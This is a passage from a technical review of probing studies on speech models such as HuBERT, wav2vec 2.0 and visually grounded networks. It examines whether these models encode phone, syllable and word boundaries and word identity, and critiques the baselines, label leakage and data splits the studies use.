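Strgar and Harwath trained classifiers on hand-labelled boundaries. In one version, they kept wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT frozen and trained convolutional layers to combine the activations of all the transformer layers. In the other, they added a single output layer and retrained the whole network. Under strict scoring, the results were:

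| Network | TIMIT F | TIMIT R-value | Buckeye F | Buckeye R-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| HuBERT, frozen | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| wav2vec 2.0, retrained | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| HuBERT, retrained | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Blind grids, which place boundaries at regular intervals without using the audio, score far lower. Retraining the networks barely improved on leaving them frozen, so the frozen activations already contained almost everything the classifiers needed. But the classifier on the frozen networks was very large for a probe. Each of the 12 transformer layers had its own convolution, nine frames wide with 768 channels, for a total of about 64 million weights. After further convolutions, each decision could draw on 19 frames, or 380 milliseconds. A probe of this size can learn much of the boundary detection itself.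 An earlier recurrent network, trained for the task without self-supervised pre-training, had an F of 0.91 on TIMIT under the same scoring, so pre-training may have added only two or three points.

Strgar and Harwath also tried training without true boundaries, using labels predicted by another model that was itself trained on unlabelled speech. On TIMIT, the classifier on frozen HuBERT reached an F of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the model that supplied its labels. HuBERT's activations apparently helped the classifier correct some of the errors in those labels.

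Small differences in boundary-detection scores are hard to interpret because the scores depend on which reference boundaries are used. Wang and colleagues compared TIMIT's hand-marked phone boundaries with those of the Montreal Forced Aligner and found an F-score of only 0.84, even with a tolerance of 40 milliseconds. A classifier trained on hand-marked boundaries can score higher than the aligner by learning the annotators' conventions, such as where they separate a stop's closure from its burst.

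Label errors can also make a network look worse than it is. Muthu and colleagues probed Whisper with Mandarin recordings of people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes articulation imprecise. The best F was 0.33 for the original recordings, 0.44 for synthetic versions that imitated the speakers and 0.59 for synthetic speech in a neutral voice. They conclude that Whisper represents phone boundaries less clearly in dysarthric speech, but acknowledge that the aligner that supplied the labels is also less reliable on such speech. Some of the difference may therefore come from the labels.

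### Word boundaries

Pasad and colleagues chose the distance measure, window and threshold that gave the best F on about 2,000 LibriSpeech utterances. They then applied the same settings to conversational speech from Buckeye, with these results for each network's best layer:

| Network | Layer | Precision | Recall | F | R-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
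| WavLM | 8 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| HuBERT | 9 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| VG-HuBERT | 10 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

These scores are far below those for phones, but words are much harder to find by chance. If words last 250 milliseconds, guessing blindly every 40 milliseconds gives an F of only 0.28. Guessing once per word gives an F of 0.16 and an R-value of 0.28. All four networks therefore have a higher F than blind guessing. The R-value for wav2vec 2.0 is lower than that of one blind guess per word because the method placed about 75 percent too many boundaries.

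Pasad and colleagues attribute the low R-values to tuning for F alone. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* also shows that the R-value depends on the goal of tuning. Using peaks in the same HuBERT layer's activations on LibriSpeech, it found an R-value of 0.53 with settings chosen to maximize that score, but 0.25 with settings chosen to produce the most consistent groups of similar words.

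Later work found much more word information in HuBERT by using labels. In *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) averaged HuBERT's activations over many words of the same duration, frame by frame, and projected the averages onto a plane. The average moved almost once around a circle from the start of the word to its end. They found similar circles in nine other trained speech models.

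To find boundaries, they projected every frame of an utterance onto such a plane and measured its angle from the first frame. The angle rises and falls as the activations move around the circle, so they placed a boundary at each low point. They fitted the plane to 10 hours of speech with known word boundaries, so the probe is supervised, although its final step uses only two numbers per frame. On LibriSpeech's test recordings, the probe reached an F-score of 0.64 and an R-value of 0.70, compared with 0.44 and 0.52 for placing boundaries at peaks in the distance between adjacent frames.

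The development recordings allow a comparison with several controls, all with a tolerance of 20 milliseconds:

| Boundaries scored as word boundaries | F | Over-segmentation | R-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True phone boundaries | 0.47 | 2.25 | −0.92 |
| True syllable boundaries | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Peaks in HuBERT | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| Circular method, HuBERT | 0.66 | −0.05 | 0.71 |
| Circular method, untrained HuBERT | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.35 |

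The phone result comes from Malan and colleagues, and the others come from Naowarat and colleagues. The untrained network did little better than blind guessing, so the circular method depends on something HuBERT learned. This was not obvious from the averaged activations, because they also moved in a rough circle in the untrained network. A pattern in averages may be too weak or inconsistent to show up in individual words.

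### Words, or cues that accompany them

A detector that found every syllable boundary correctly and marked each one as a word boundary would score an F of 0.86, higher than any of the networks, because most words in running English speech have one syllable. Malan and colleagues got an F of 0.67 using true syllable boundaries from a different program, which sometimes merged sounds across words. This was still higher than either of their own methods scored. They listened to the segments their methods had found, and many were one-syllable words.

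Malan and colleagues also ran peak picking on five languages, using a HuBERT pre-trained on English. The R-values were 0.61 for English, 0.61 for French, 0.58 for Mandarin, 0.42 for German and 0.68 for Wolof. Since this network could not have learned French or Wolof words, its success in those languages must come from more general cues. But the acoustic input alone is not enough. In one of their systems, looking for peaks in MFCCs instead of HuBERT's activations lowered the R-value on English from 0.53 to 0.42.

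Scoring words of different lengths separately helps test whether a method finds words or only syllables. Naowarat and colleagues found that, on longer words, the circular method had a higher F than true syllable boundaries and placed far fewer false boundaries inside the words. This is better evidence that HuBERT tracks word-sized units than the overall F, which short words dominate. But the labelled plane may still have captured cues that accompany word boundaries.

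Pauses are the simplest such cue, because any measure of loudness can find a boundary marked by silence. To control for this, a researcher can leave out boundaries next to a silence or at the edge of an utterance and score only those between words that run together. A detector based on loudness alone should serve as a baseline, though it will also mark false boundaries at closures within words, such as the second b of *baby*.

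Speakers also tend to lengthen the sounds at the end of a word, especially before a break between phrases. A network may encode this lengthening without recognizing the word. To control for this, a researcher could compare word-final syllables with syllables of the same duration inside longer words, or synthesize each sentence with fixed phone durations. If the probe fails on the synthesized speech, it was probably relying on lengthening.

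Some phone sequences are rare within words but common across boundaries. English has almost no words that contain [v] followed by [ð], for example, but the sequence occurs in *of the*. *BabyLM's First Words* (2025) tested how informative such patterns are by training language models on strings of phonemes in many languages, without any audio. Probes found word boundaries in these models significantly better than in untrained ones. Speech networks may use the same cue, since removing information about three-phone sequences from HuBERT made word segmentation worse in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*

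One way to control for phone sequences is to give a classifier only the phones around each possible boundary. *From phonemes to images* (2016) included such a baseline, using short phoneme sequences, when it probed a network that received phonemes as input. A stricter test uses only phone pairs that occur equally often within and across words, such as [st] in *faster* and *this time*. The pair then gives no clue to the boundary, although phones further away still might.

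If a probe passes all these tests, researchers could then run it on sentences made of invented words that follow English sound patterns. If it finds boundaries between real words much better than boundaries between invented words with matching durations and phone sequences, the most likely explanation is familiarity with the real words.

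## Testing for word identity

A spoken word is a string of phonemes, so if a layer encodes /k/, /æ/ and /t/ in that order, a probe can identify *cat* even if nothing in the network corresponds to the word as a unit. Any network that encodes phonemes well should therefore do well on a word probe. Finding out whether its activations contain anything about words beyond their phonemes is harder.

### Where in a word the information is

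Pasad and colleagues compared ten models, including two sizes each of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) showed similar amounts of word information in models that performed very differently on a test that used the distance between averaged activations to decide whether two recordings contained the same word.

The differences shrank when Pasad and colleagues trained a recurrent network on each model's activations. On conversational speech, average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) ranged from 0.93 with the smaller wav2vec 2.0 to 0.98 with the larger WavLM. An earlier system had reached 0.84 with log-Mel features. But the recurrent networks learned from the words' phone sequences, so these scores mainly show that the activations distinguish pronunciations well.

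In every model, a word's identity was easiest to decode from frames near its centre. The network may gather information about the whole word there, but phonetic context would produce the same pattern. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* found that a frame encodes its own phone and the ones immediately before and after it, so the middle frame of *cat* can encode all three of the word's phones. A frame in the [k] encodes the last phone of the preceding word and only a weak trace of the [t].

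Pasad and colleagues also found that activations correlated with parts of speech and with categories of meaning. However, their reference vectors are the same for every recording of a word. *Light*, for example, counts as 52 percent noun and 41 percent adjective regardless of how the speaker used it. A layer can match such vectors by encoding which word it is, which it can do by encoding the phonemes.

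### Similar sounds and similar meanings

Choi and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as *dog* and *dig*, with pairs that have related meanings, such as *dog* and *puppy*. They took the synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. They counted two words as near-homophones if the number of edits between their phoneme strings, divided by the length of the longer string, was at most 0.4. For *mind* and *mound*, the result is 0.25. Only about one random pair in 1,000 meets this threshold.

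For the main comparison, Choi and colleagues ran each spoken word through the network on its own, averaged its frames and compared the averages by cosine similarity. In every layer of six models, near-homophones were more similar than synonyms, and synonyms were more similar than random pairs. English words also resembled their synonyms in other languages more than they resembled random words, even in a WavLM trained only on English. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models may have a limited ability to translate. The resemblance might also arise because some of these synonyms, such as English and Spanish *animal*, sound alike.

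In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Robin Huo and Ewan Dunbar object that irrelevant dimensions can mask information that a few directions encode clearly. Suppose two words have identical activations except in directions that account for 2 percent of each vector's squared length. If the vectors are at right angles in those directions, their cosine similarity is still 0.98, but a linear probe could separate the words easily. Choi and colleagues give a similar warning about their own result, which shows that sound influences the distances between words more than meaning does, but doesn't show how much a trained probe could find.

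Tasks that seem to require meaning do not settle the question either. Choi and colleagues tested two datasets of spoken commands, in which a model must identify what the speaker wants. A decision tree given only word counts almost always matched or beat frozen speech models, and it classified one dataset perfectly under the standard split.

A probe can instead look for the directions that best separate words. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* trained a linear projection of wav2vec 2.0 to bring recordings of the same word together and push different words apart. It then tested analogies, such as adding the difference between *shirt* and *shirts* to *cheese* to get *cheeses*. Switching between nouns and verbs, as from *daughters* to *owns*, lowered the correct answer by only about 7 places in a ranking of 334,000 recordings, compared with about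 35 places without the projection. Analogies also worked with pairs such as *beside* and *besides*, where the final sound is not a plural or verb ending. Even directions chosen to distinguish words therefore seem to follow regular sound patterns more than grammar.

### Words with the same phonemes

Homophones offer a stricter test because they share the same phonemes. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) uses French pairs such as *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books"). A recognizer has to get the number from another word, such as the singular *le* or the plural *les*.

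The study used 1,000 recordings in which five recognizers had correctly transcribed both the homophone and the word that marks its number. In a recognizer based on wav2vec 2.0, the number-marking word contributed clearly to the homophone's activations, especially in layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. In an untrained copy of that recognizer, its contribution was low in every layer. Whisper distinguished the homophones mostly in its decoder, the part that writes the transcript.

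So a word's frames can contain information that its own phonemes do not provide. But these recognizers had learned French spelling from transcripts, and *livre* and *livres* differ only in number, so the test is more about grammar than word identity.

Even homophones can differ slightly in sound. *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (Tseng, Ernestus and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,000 recordings of 35 English homophone pairs from US television news. Words such as *wait* and *weight* differed in pronunciation even after the researchers accounted for duration, and the words' meanings in context partly predicted the differences. A homophone probe therefore needs a baseline that uses only acoustic features.

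### Subtracting the phonemes

Huo and Dunbar took the opposite approach, keeping ordinary words and trying to remove the phonemes from the activations. They used the smaller HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on a LibriSpeech development set and labeled every frame with its phoneme and with one of 8,217 words. A linear probe then predicted the word from a single frame.

To remove the phonemes, they used residualization. After standardizing the activations, they fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If $h_i$ is the activation of frame $i$ and $z_i$ codes its phoneme, the regression finds the matrix $B$ that minimizes

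$$\sum_i\lVert h_i-Bz_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert B\rVert^2$$

and the new probe receives the residual $r_i=h_i-Bz_i$. For a phoneme $k$ with $n_k$ frames and mean activation $\bar h_k$, the fitted value is

$$b_k=\frac{n_k}{n_k+\alpha}\,\bar h_k$$

if the regression has no separate constant term. Huo and Dunbar chose $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1, so for a common phoneme this amounts to subtracting its mean from each of its frames.

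Huo and Dunbar repeated the procedure with diphones, which combine the current phoneme with the one before or after it, and with triphones, which include both neighbours. The triphone /kæt/ is also a complete word, so subtracting its mean could remove information about the word *cat*. To avoid this, they fitted the regression without frames whose phoneme, diphone or triphone contained the whole word.

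Before any subtraction, the probe could identify few words from the last convolutional layer. Accuracy rose sharply in the transformer and peaked somewhat above 90 percent, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting phonemes left this pattern intact, with peaks still above 90 percent. Subtracting diphones lowered accuracy slightly more in the earlier layers.

Subtracting triphones lowered accuracy substantially in most layers. In the peak layers, the effect depended on word length, with accuracy dropping substantially for words of three to six phonemes but staying well above both baselines. Guessing the most common word of the right length is correct at most 14.9 percent of the time for these words, and guessing the most common word for the triphone is correct 50.3 percent of the time. Huo and Dunbar conclude that these layers encode words partly independently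 of the local phonemes.

### A gain in word discovery

The same subtraction helped an algorithm find words without word labels. Malan, van Niekerk and Kamper (2024), in *Unsupervised Word Discovery*, combined peak picking with clustering of the segments between the boundaries. Huo and Dunbar applied this method to HuBERT's ninth layer, with 13,967 clusters. They scored the clusters by normalized edit distance, which compares the phoneme strings of every two segments in the same cluster. Lower values mean more consistent clusters. With Malan and colleagues' settings, the results were:

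| Subtracted from HuBERT | Normalized edit distance | F-score for whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.508 | 0.162 |
| Phonemes | 0.463 | 0.169 |
| Left-hand diphones | 0.490 | 0.162 |
| Right-hand diphones | 0.474 | 0.160 |
| Triphones | 0.556 | 0.136 |

The gain from subtracting phonemes depends on the settings. Subtraction lowered the edit distance from 0.527 to 0.478 with the settings that gave the best boundaries, but only from 0.443 to 0.439 with the settings that had given the lowest edit distance before subtraction.

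Huo and Dunbar take the improvement as evidence that removing phonemes can make other information more accessible. But normalized edit distance compares phonemes, so a lower value means that the words in each cluster sound more alike. It isn't evidence that the clusters capture anything else about words. The subtraction also used the true phoneme and its timing at every frame, and this information may have helped the clustering.

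### How subtracting a label can add it

To check that the phonemes were gone, Huo and Dunbar trained a probe to predict them from the residuals. If the removal had been complete, accuracy should have fallen to about 11.6 percent, the share of the most common phoneme. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Network and input | Convolutional output | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
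|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, before subtraction | 46 | 70 | 82 | 86 | 87 | 87 |
| HuBERT, after subtraction | 78 | 48 | 29 | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| HuBERT, subtraction without standardizing | 100 | 97 | 80 | 58 | 68 | 82 |
| wav2vec 2.0, before subtraction | 51 | 72 | 83 | 85 | 74 | 74 |
| wav2vec 2.0, after subtraction | 35 | 32 | 27 | 28 | 60 | 51 |
| wav2vec 2.0, subtraction without standardizing | 100 | 89 | 67 | 66 | 98 | 99 |

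After the step meant to remove phoneme information, phoneme accuracy stayed near 28 percent in the middle layers but rose from 46 to 78 percent in HuBERT's convolutional output. A linear probe on $r=h-Bz$ can beat the best linear probe on $h$ only by using the $Bz$ term, which depends on the true label.

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) helps explain this. If every class has the same mean activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. The usual loss for training linear probes is convex, and if the means differ, some linear classifier can beat a constant guess on it. Subtracting each phoneme's exact mean would make all the means zero, so the remaining accuracy suggests that the regression missed some means, by different amounts for different phonemes. Subtraction then adds the same error to every frame of a phoneme, and a probe can learn to recognize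 these errors.

Even tiny errors in these estimates can reveal the phoneme. Suppose one number in the activation is always close to 1, whatever the phoneme, with a standard deviation of 0.001. With 1,000 frames of /p/, 200 of /b/ and $\alpha=1$, the formula above gives estimates of 0.999 and 0.995. Subtracting each estimate from its phoneme's activations leaves about 0.001 for /p/ and 0.005 for /b/, a gap of four standard deviations, so a linear probe can separate the two phonemes almost perfectly.

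Standardizing first prevents this error by setting the overall mean to zero. The error may explain why skipping that step produced accuracies of up to 100 percent. Huo and Dunbar instead suggest that the cause is a difference in shape between the distributions of different phonemes. By the theorem, however, shape alone should not help a linear probe if the means are equal. Unequal means therefore seem the more likely cause, although Huo and Dunbar did not test this inference.

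Huo and Dunbar explain the 28 percent. They left out one-phoneme words when fitting the regression, so it had to estimate the vowel of *I* from words such as *time*. If the vowel has different activations in *I*, subtracting that estimate leaves a difference. When they included frames from one-phoneme words in the fit, phoneme accuracy fell below 16 percent in layers 1 to 10 of both networks. This supports the explanation for those layers, but they don't report such a result for the convolutional output, where accuracy had risen.

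Similar problems occur outside speech networks. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) tried to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from features of people's speech. When they used regression to remove the influence of depression, which often accompanies ADHD, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.71 to 0.91. It was still 0.84 when they first shuffled the features so that they contained no information about the diagnosis, which means the regression had leaked information into them. They found this leakage with nonlinear classifiers and thought it unlikely with linear ones, but the result for HuBERT's convolutional output suggests that linear probes are not always safe.

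EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns that subtraction based on the true label can make the label easier for a nonlinear network to extract, even when it removes all the linear information. A safer method is ordinary LEACE, which changes each activation to

$$h'=h-W^{+}PW(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation, $W$ rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Fitting it requires labels, but applying it to a new frame does not, so it cannot add that frame's label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) cautions that nonlinear probes may still recover the label after this kind of erasure.

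With 39 phoneme labels, LEACE removes at most 38 of the 768 directions, but with thousands of triphone labels it could remove all 768. A researcher could avoid this by coding the previous, current and next phonemes separately, which would limit the loss to 114 directions.

### Could leakage explain the word scores?

Leaked labels alone cannot explain the word scores. The subtraction can leak only the triphone label it used, and knowing the triphone is enough to identify the word only 50.3 percent of the time. However, this figure covers words of all lengths, and a triphone may identify a long word more often than a short one. A separate triphone baseline for each length would make the comparison fairer.

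Huo and Dunbar also point out that phoneme accuracy after subtraction is nearly flat across the middle layers while word accuracy varies, so the two probes seem to rely on different information. This is a good argument that the current phoneme doesn't explain the word accuracy, but they report no equivalent check for triphones. If the triphone can still be decoded after the subtraction, a word probe could combine it with traces of more distant phones.

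Short words are another problem. If a triphone occurs only as a complete word, the regression has no frames for estimating its mean, so there may be little or nothing to subtract. When Huo and Dunbar included frames from complete-word triphones in the regression, accuracy on three-phoneme words dropped substantially. Words of four or more phonemes are better evidence because no triphone can contain them.

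How the data were split may matter more than any of this. Huo and Dunbar used five-fold cross-validation, but they do not say whether all frames of a spoken word stayed in the same fold. Many of the 8,217 words are probably rare in a development set, and the probe can learn a word that occurs only once only if some of that recording's frames are in the training data. Accuracy above 90 percent would be hard to reach unless frames from the same recording were in both the training and test data, so this may have happened, though this too is an inference. The probe, which has about 6.3 million parameters, could then identify a word from anything that stays constant during one recording of it, such as the surrounding speech.

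Holding out whole utterances and scoring only words that also occur in the training data would remove this problem. Hamdan and colleagues' shuffling test would then show how much the subtracted labels contribute. The researcher would shuffle the activations among frames, subtract the regression's predictions for the true phonemes, and retrain the word probe. Any score above the majority baseline would have to come from the labels.

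### Word units or long-range phonetic context

Huo and Dunbar accept that a network might gather enough phonetic context to identify a word without representing the word as a unit, but they think the success on long words is still notable. During training, HuBERT has to fill gaps of at least 10 frames (200 milliseconds), which is only about three phonemes at an average of about 65 milliseconds each. The training targets are clusters of individual frames. A network trained this way could therefore have learned to represent only short phoneme sequences.

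HuBERT can use about two seconds of audio on either side of a frame, which is enough to cover whole words. A six-phoneme word lasts about 390 milliseconds. Meng and colleagues, who measured that context, also trained networks to classify phones and words directly. HuBERT's upper layers depended on the surrounding audio about as much as the phone classifier did, and much less than the word classifier. Across self-supervised models, word probes made many errors in the first few layers and improved only once the layers used enough context. This fits an explanation based on phonetic context, but it does not rule out word units. The self-supervised models had slightly lower word error rates than the word classifier even though they used less context.

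Subtracting triphones also leaves weaker traces of phones two places away, which a linear probe trained on thousands of words could combine to identify the word. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a frame contains more information about its word than the current phoneme provides, but it does not yet show that HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0 has a separate representation of the word.

A better test would train a word probe only on frames from the first phone of each word and apply it to frames from the last phone, in new utterances. The probe should still work if the network marks every frame of *cat* with the same word signal, but it should mostly fail if the frames only encode phones by position. This is because the [t] is two phones ahead at the start of *cat* and the current phone at the end, and the network encodes these two positions in different directions. Neither Huo and Dunbar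 nor Pasad and colleagues ran this test.

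## Phones, syllables and words in networks trained on images and spoken captions

A visually grounded speech model is trained only to match spoken captions with images. Unlike HuBERT, which learns by predicting labels for individual frames and from which researchers can, unsurprisingly, decode phones, it has no frame-level targets. Nothing in a photograph of a dog corresponds to the sound [d]. If training makes phones, syllables or words easier to decode from such a network, they are by-products of learning what captions are about.

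Khorrami and Räsänen call the idea behind this the latent language hypothesis. Suppose a learner has heard the speech $x_0,\dots,x_t$ and now sees $v_t$. Learning means finding the parameters $\theta$ that make the sights as predictable as possible from the speech:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\ p(v_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_t,\theta)\quad\text{for all } t$$

According to the hypothesis, units of language emerge in the layers between speech and vision because they help with this prediction. A network could instead have learned to match speech with pictures without representing any unit that linguists recognize.

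Alishahi and colleagues and Khorrami and Räsänen both took their image vectors from VGG-16, a classifier trained on photographs with object labels. Nobody labeled the speech, but the networks started with visual categories that match many English nouns. This makes the test slightly less strict than it sounds, and it makes phones a more surprising by-product of training than words.

### The 2017 network, layer by layer

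The network of Alishahi and colleagues was trained on captions that a Google synthesizer read in a single voice. Chrupała notes that this speech has no changes of tempo, no hesitations and no noise. A convolutional layer first cuts the frame rate to a third. Five recurrent layers follow, and an attention layer then takes a weighted average over time to produce the embedding, a single vector for the whole caption. During training, this vector is compared with the image.

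The logistic phoneme probe did poorly on both the MFCCs and the convolutional layer. Its accuracy was highest on recurrent layers 1 and 2 and declined in later layers, though it could still identify many phonemes from layer 5.

An ABX test, which needs no trained probe, showed the same pattern. Alishahi and colleagues synthesized consonant–vowel syllables of American English and grouped them into 34,288 triples such as *be*, *me* and *my*, in which *my* should lie closer to *me* than to *be*.

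| Representation | Share of triples correct |
|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.72 |
| Convolutional layer | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| Embedding | 0.67 |

The embedding scored below the acoustic input. This makes sense because the embedding only has to match a picture, though a lone syllable is also an unusual input for a network trained on whole captions. All the syllables came from a synthesizer, so the test does not show whether the network recognizes a phoneme across human voices.

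Triples were harder when the two competing sounds belonged to the same class, such as two vowels or two fricatives. The hidden layers still outperformed the MFCCs on these triples. Vowels were the easiest to tell apart, but accuracy on them fell the most in higher layers. Accuracy on fricatives and approximants started low and peaked around recurrent layer 2. The results for nasals and affricates were erratic, probably because there were few triples for these classes.

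Alishahi and colleagues also examined which phonemes the network treats as similar. They averaged the vectors of each phoneme and built a tree by repeatedly merging the closest groups. In recurrent layer 1, the branches largely matched the classes that linguists use, with some exceptions such as the voiced plosives /b/ and /g/, which ended up among rounded back vowels. They then cut the tree into as many groups as there are classes and scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings beyond chance. The match dropped from the MFCCs to the convolutional layer and recovered markedly in recurrent layer 1. They suspect that the drop came from averaging and the lower frame rate.

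Their last test used synonyms to separate form from meaning. They chose 25 pairs of words that can replace each other in a sentence, such as the nouns *play* and *show*. For each pair, they synthesized each caption twice, once with each word, and trained a logistic classifier to tell which word a caption contained. The classifier rarely made errors with any of the recurrent layers but made them fairly often with the embedding, so the attention layer seems to discard much of the difference in sound between words that mean the same. Since the classifier needs to find only one difference in sound between the two words, the test concerns phonological form in general.

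### Three encoders and three sizes of unit

None of these 2017 tests included an untrained network, and all of them used synthetic speech. Khorrami and Räsänen addressed both problems and tested phones, syllables and words with the same measures. They trained three speech encoders:

- CNN0 has five convolutional layers and follows an earlier design by Harwath and Glass.
- CNN1 has six convolutional layers. Khorrami and Räsänen chose the stretch of audio that each layer covers to suit phones in the lower layers and syllables and words in the higher ones.
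- The recurrent encoder is a shorter version of the 2017 network, with one convolutional and three recurrent layers.

They trained each encoder once on about 566,000 synthetic captions in eight voices and once on nearly 400,000 captions that people spoke spontaneously. They probed the encoders with 5,000 held-out synthetic captions and 6,253 utterances from home recordings of caregivers talking to four infants. They averaged the activations over each phone, syllable or word and kept only types with at least 50 examples. In the synthetic test set, this left 47 phones, 232 syllables and 168 words.

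Single neurons separated phones, syllables and words poorly, but whole layers did much better. Phone purity was nearly 0.3 in the fourth layer of CNN1, close to twice the input's. Word purity reached about 0.45 in the fifth layer, and syllable purity was slightly lower. Syllable and word purity did not rise like this in the untrained encoders, so the deeper layers' wider audio window cannot explain the gain.

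Using activations from CNN1, the nearest-neighbour classifier reached an unweighted average recall (UAR) of about 80 percent for phones, syllables and words. With the log-Mel input, UAR was below 40 percent for phones and below 20 percent for syllables and words. When CNN1 was trained on real speech, UAR on the synthetic captions was around 70 percent. Scores on the home recordings were lower, but the pattern across layers was the same. Activations from untrained encoders also gave higher scores than the log-Mel input, but the improvement was much smaller than with trained encoders.

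The 80 percent figure may overstate the networks' performance. The synthesizer joins recorded pieces of speech, and the training and test utterances share its eight voices, so a nearest-neighbour classifier could sometimes succeed by finding the same recorded piece in its training data. But the classifier had the same advantage with the log-Mel input and still did badly, so most of the improvement must come from the network.

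The similar results for syllables and words are hard to interpret separately because many of the words had only one syllable. Khorrami and Räsänen acknowledge that using English limits their ability to tell the two levels apart.

### Boundary scores that training barely changes

Khorrami and Räsänen also looked for boundaries in the activations. They tried the overall strength of a layer's activity, how evenly that activity is spread over neurons, and a linear regression from the activations to a curve that peaks at each true boundary. The regression worked best. The highest F-scores on synthetic speech were 0.66 for phones, within 20 milliseconds, and 0.64 for syllables, within 50 milliseconds.

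They fitted the regression to 2,500 utterances from the same corpus they then scored it on, and chose the peak threshold that gave the best result on the full test set. They justify this by saying that they wanted to know whether the activations reflect boundaries, not to build a tool for new speech. Overfitting is probably a minor problem, because the regression had roughly 500 weights and was fitted to tens or hundreds of thousands of frames. The scoring rule also raised the scores a little, because it counted the start and end of every utterance as correctly found. The increase was considerable for syllables and words in the home recordings, where utterances are short.

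More importantly, untrained encoders scored nearly as high as trained ones, and the gap was even smaller on the home recordings, so little of the segmentation performance comes from learning to match speech with pictures. The best network's F-score of 0.66 on the synthetic test captions is not evidence of skill either. These captions contain one phone every 67 milliseconds, and placing a boundary every 40 milliseconds, without using the audio, would give an F-score of up to 0.75. The segmentation may still beat random guesses, and Räsänen later described the results in this study as substantially above chance.

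Training made it much easier to decode which word was spoken but hardly changed how well the word's start could be decoded. A network can apparently learn to recognize words in continuous speech without first finding their boundaries. Knowing the boundaries might still help, since Khorrami and Räsänen cite a 2020 experiment by Havard, Besacier and Chevrot in which supplying them during training made a similar network much better at matching captions with images.

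### Why the studies disagree about where phones peak

A 2017 study found that phonemes were encoded most clearly in the lower recurrent layers and less clearly in the layers above. In 2021, Khorrami and Räsänen often found that phone accuracy was highest in the same layers that were best for syllables and words. They had expected it to be highest in the layers whose audio window is about as long as a phone.

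Part of the disagreement disappears when networks of the same kind are compared. In Khorrami and Räsänen's recurrent encoder, phones were most prominent in the convolutional layer or the first recurrent layer, much as in 2017. The later peaks come mainly from the convolutional encoders, which take in context gradually. Phone purity was highest in the layer that covers 135 milliseconds in CNN0 and 165 milliseconds in CNN1. Both windows are long enough to include a phone and parts of its neighbours. The first recurrent layer already has access to everything before the current frame. Phones may therefore become easiest to identify as soon as a layer can use their surroundings, which happens at different depths in different designs.

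A third convolutional network supports this explanation. In *Learning Hierarchical Discrete Linguistic Units from Visually-Grounded Speech*, Harwath, Hsu and Glass (2019) trained a 17-layer speech encoder on 400,000 spoken captions and ran an ABX test at four depths. The error rate was 19.8 percent after the first layer, 11.4 and 10.9 percent at the two middle depths, and 14.1 percent near the top.

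The results also depend on the choice of probe. The 2017 phoneme classifier was linear, whereas the 80 percent figure from 2021 came from nearest neighbours. If deeper layers encode a phone differently in each context, a linear probe will fail to identify it at an earlier layer than a nearest-neighbour probe will. Within the 2021 study, phones in CNN1 come one layer before words when measured by purity, but in the same layer when measured by the classifiers. Räsänen's later summary of the study, with phones in early layers, syllables in the middle and words deeper, fits the purity results better than the classifier results.

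The data are the least likely explanation, because Khorrami and Räsänen found similar patterns for synthetic and real speech. But the results from their recurrent encoder settle only part of the question. Its last layer outputs a single vector per caption, so only two recurrent layers can be compared frame by frame. That is too few to show the long decline that Alishahi and colleagues saw over five layers.

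### Discrete units depend on the order of training

Phones and words are categories, while a layer's activations vary continuously. Harwath and colleagues therefore built categories into the network. After each of two blocks of layers, they added a codebook of 1,024 vectors and replaced every activation $x_t$ with the nearest entry:

$$q_t=E_k,\qquad k=\arg\min_j\lVert x_t-E_j\rVert$$

Only the entry passes to the next block, so the network has to match speech with pictures using a limited set of codes. Harwath and colleagues hoped to find phone-like codes in the lower codebook and word-like codes in the upper one. They trained networks that differed only in which codebook they switched on first:

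| | Lower codebook first | Upper codebook first |
|---|---|---|
| ABX error, lower codebook | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| ABX error, upper codebook | 14.5% | 33.7% |
| Word detectors in the upper codebook | A handful | 279 |
| Correct match among the ten nearest | 76.4% | 76.0% |

A code counts as a word detector if its F1 for some word is above 0.5. One of the best, the code for *kitchen*, was right 92 percent of the time and found 89 percent of the word's occurrences. However, Harwath and colleagues counted the detectors on the training captions and took the words from an automatic transcript.

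Both networks matched captions with images almost equally well, but only one had a vocabulary of word codes. Learners with the same goal and the same experience may therefore form different units, which limits what the latent language hypothesis can predict.

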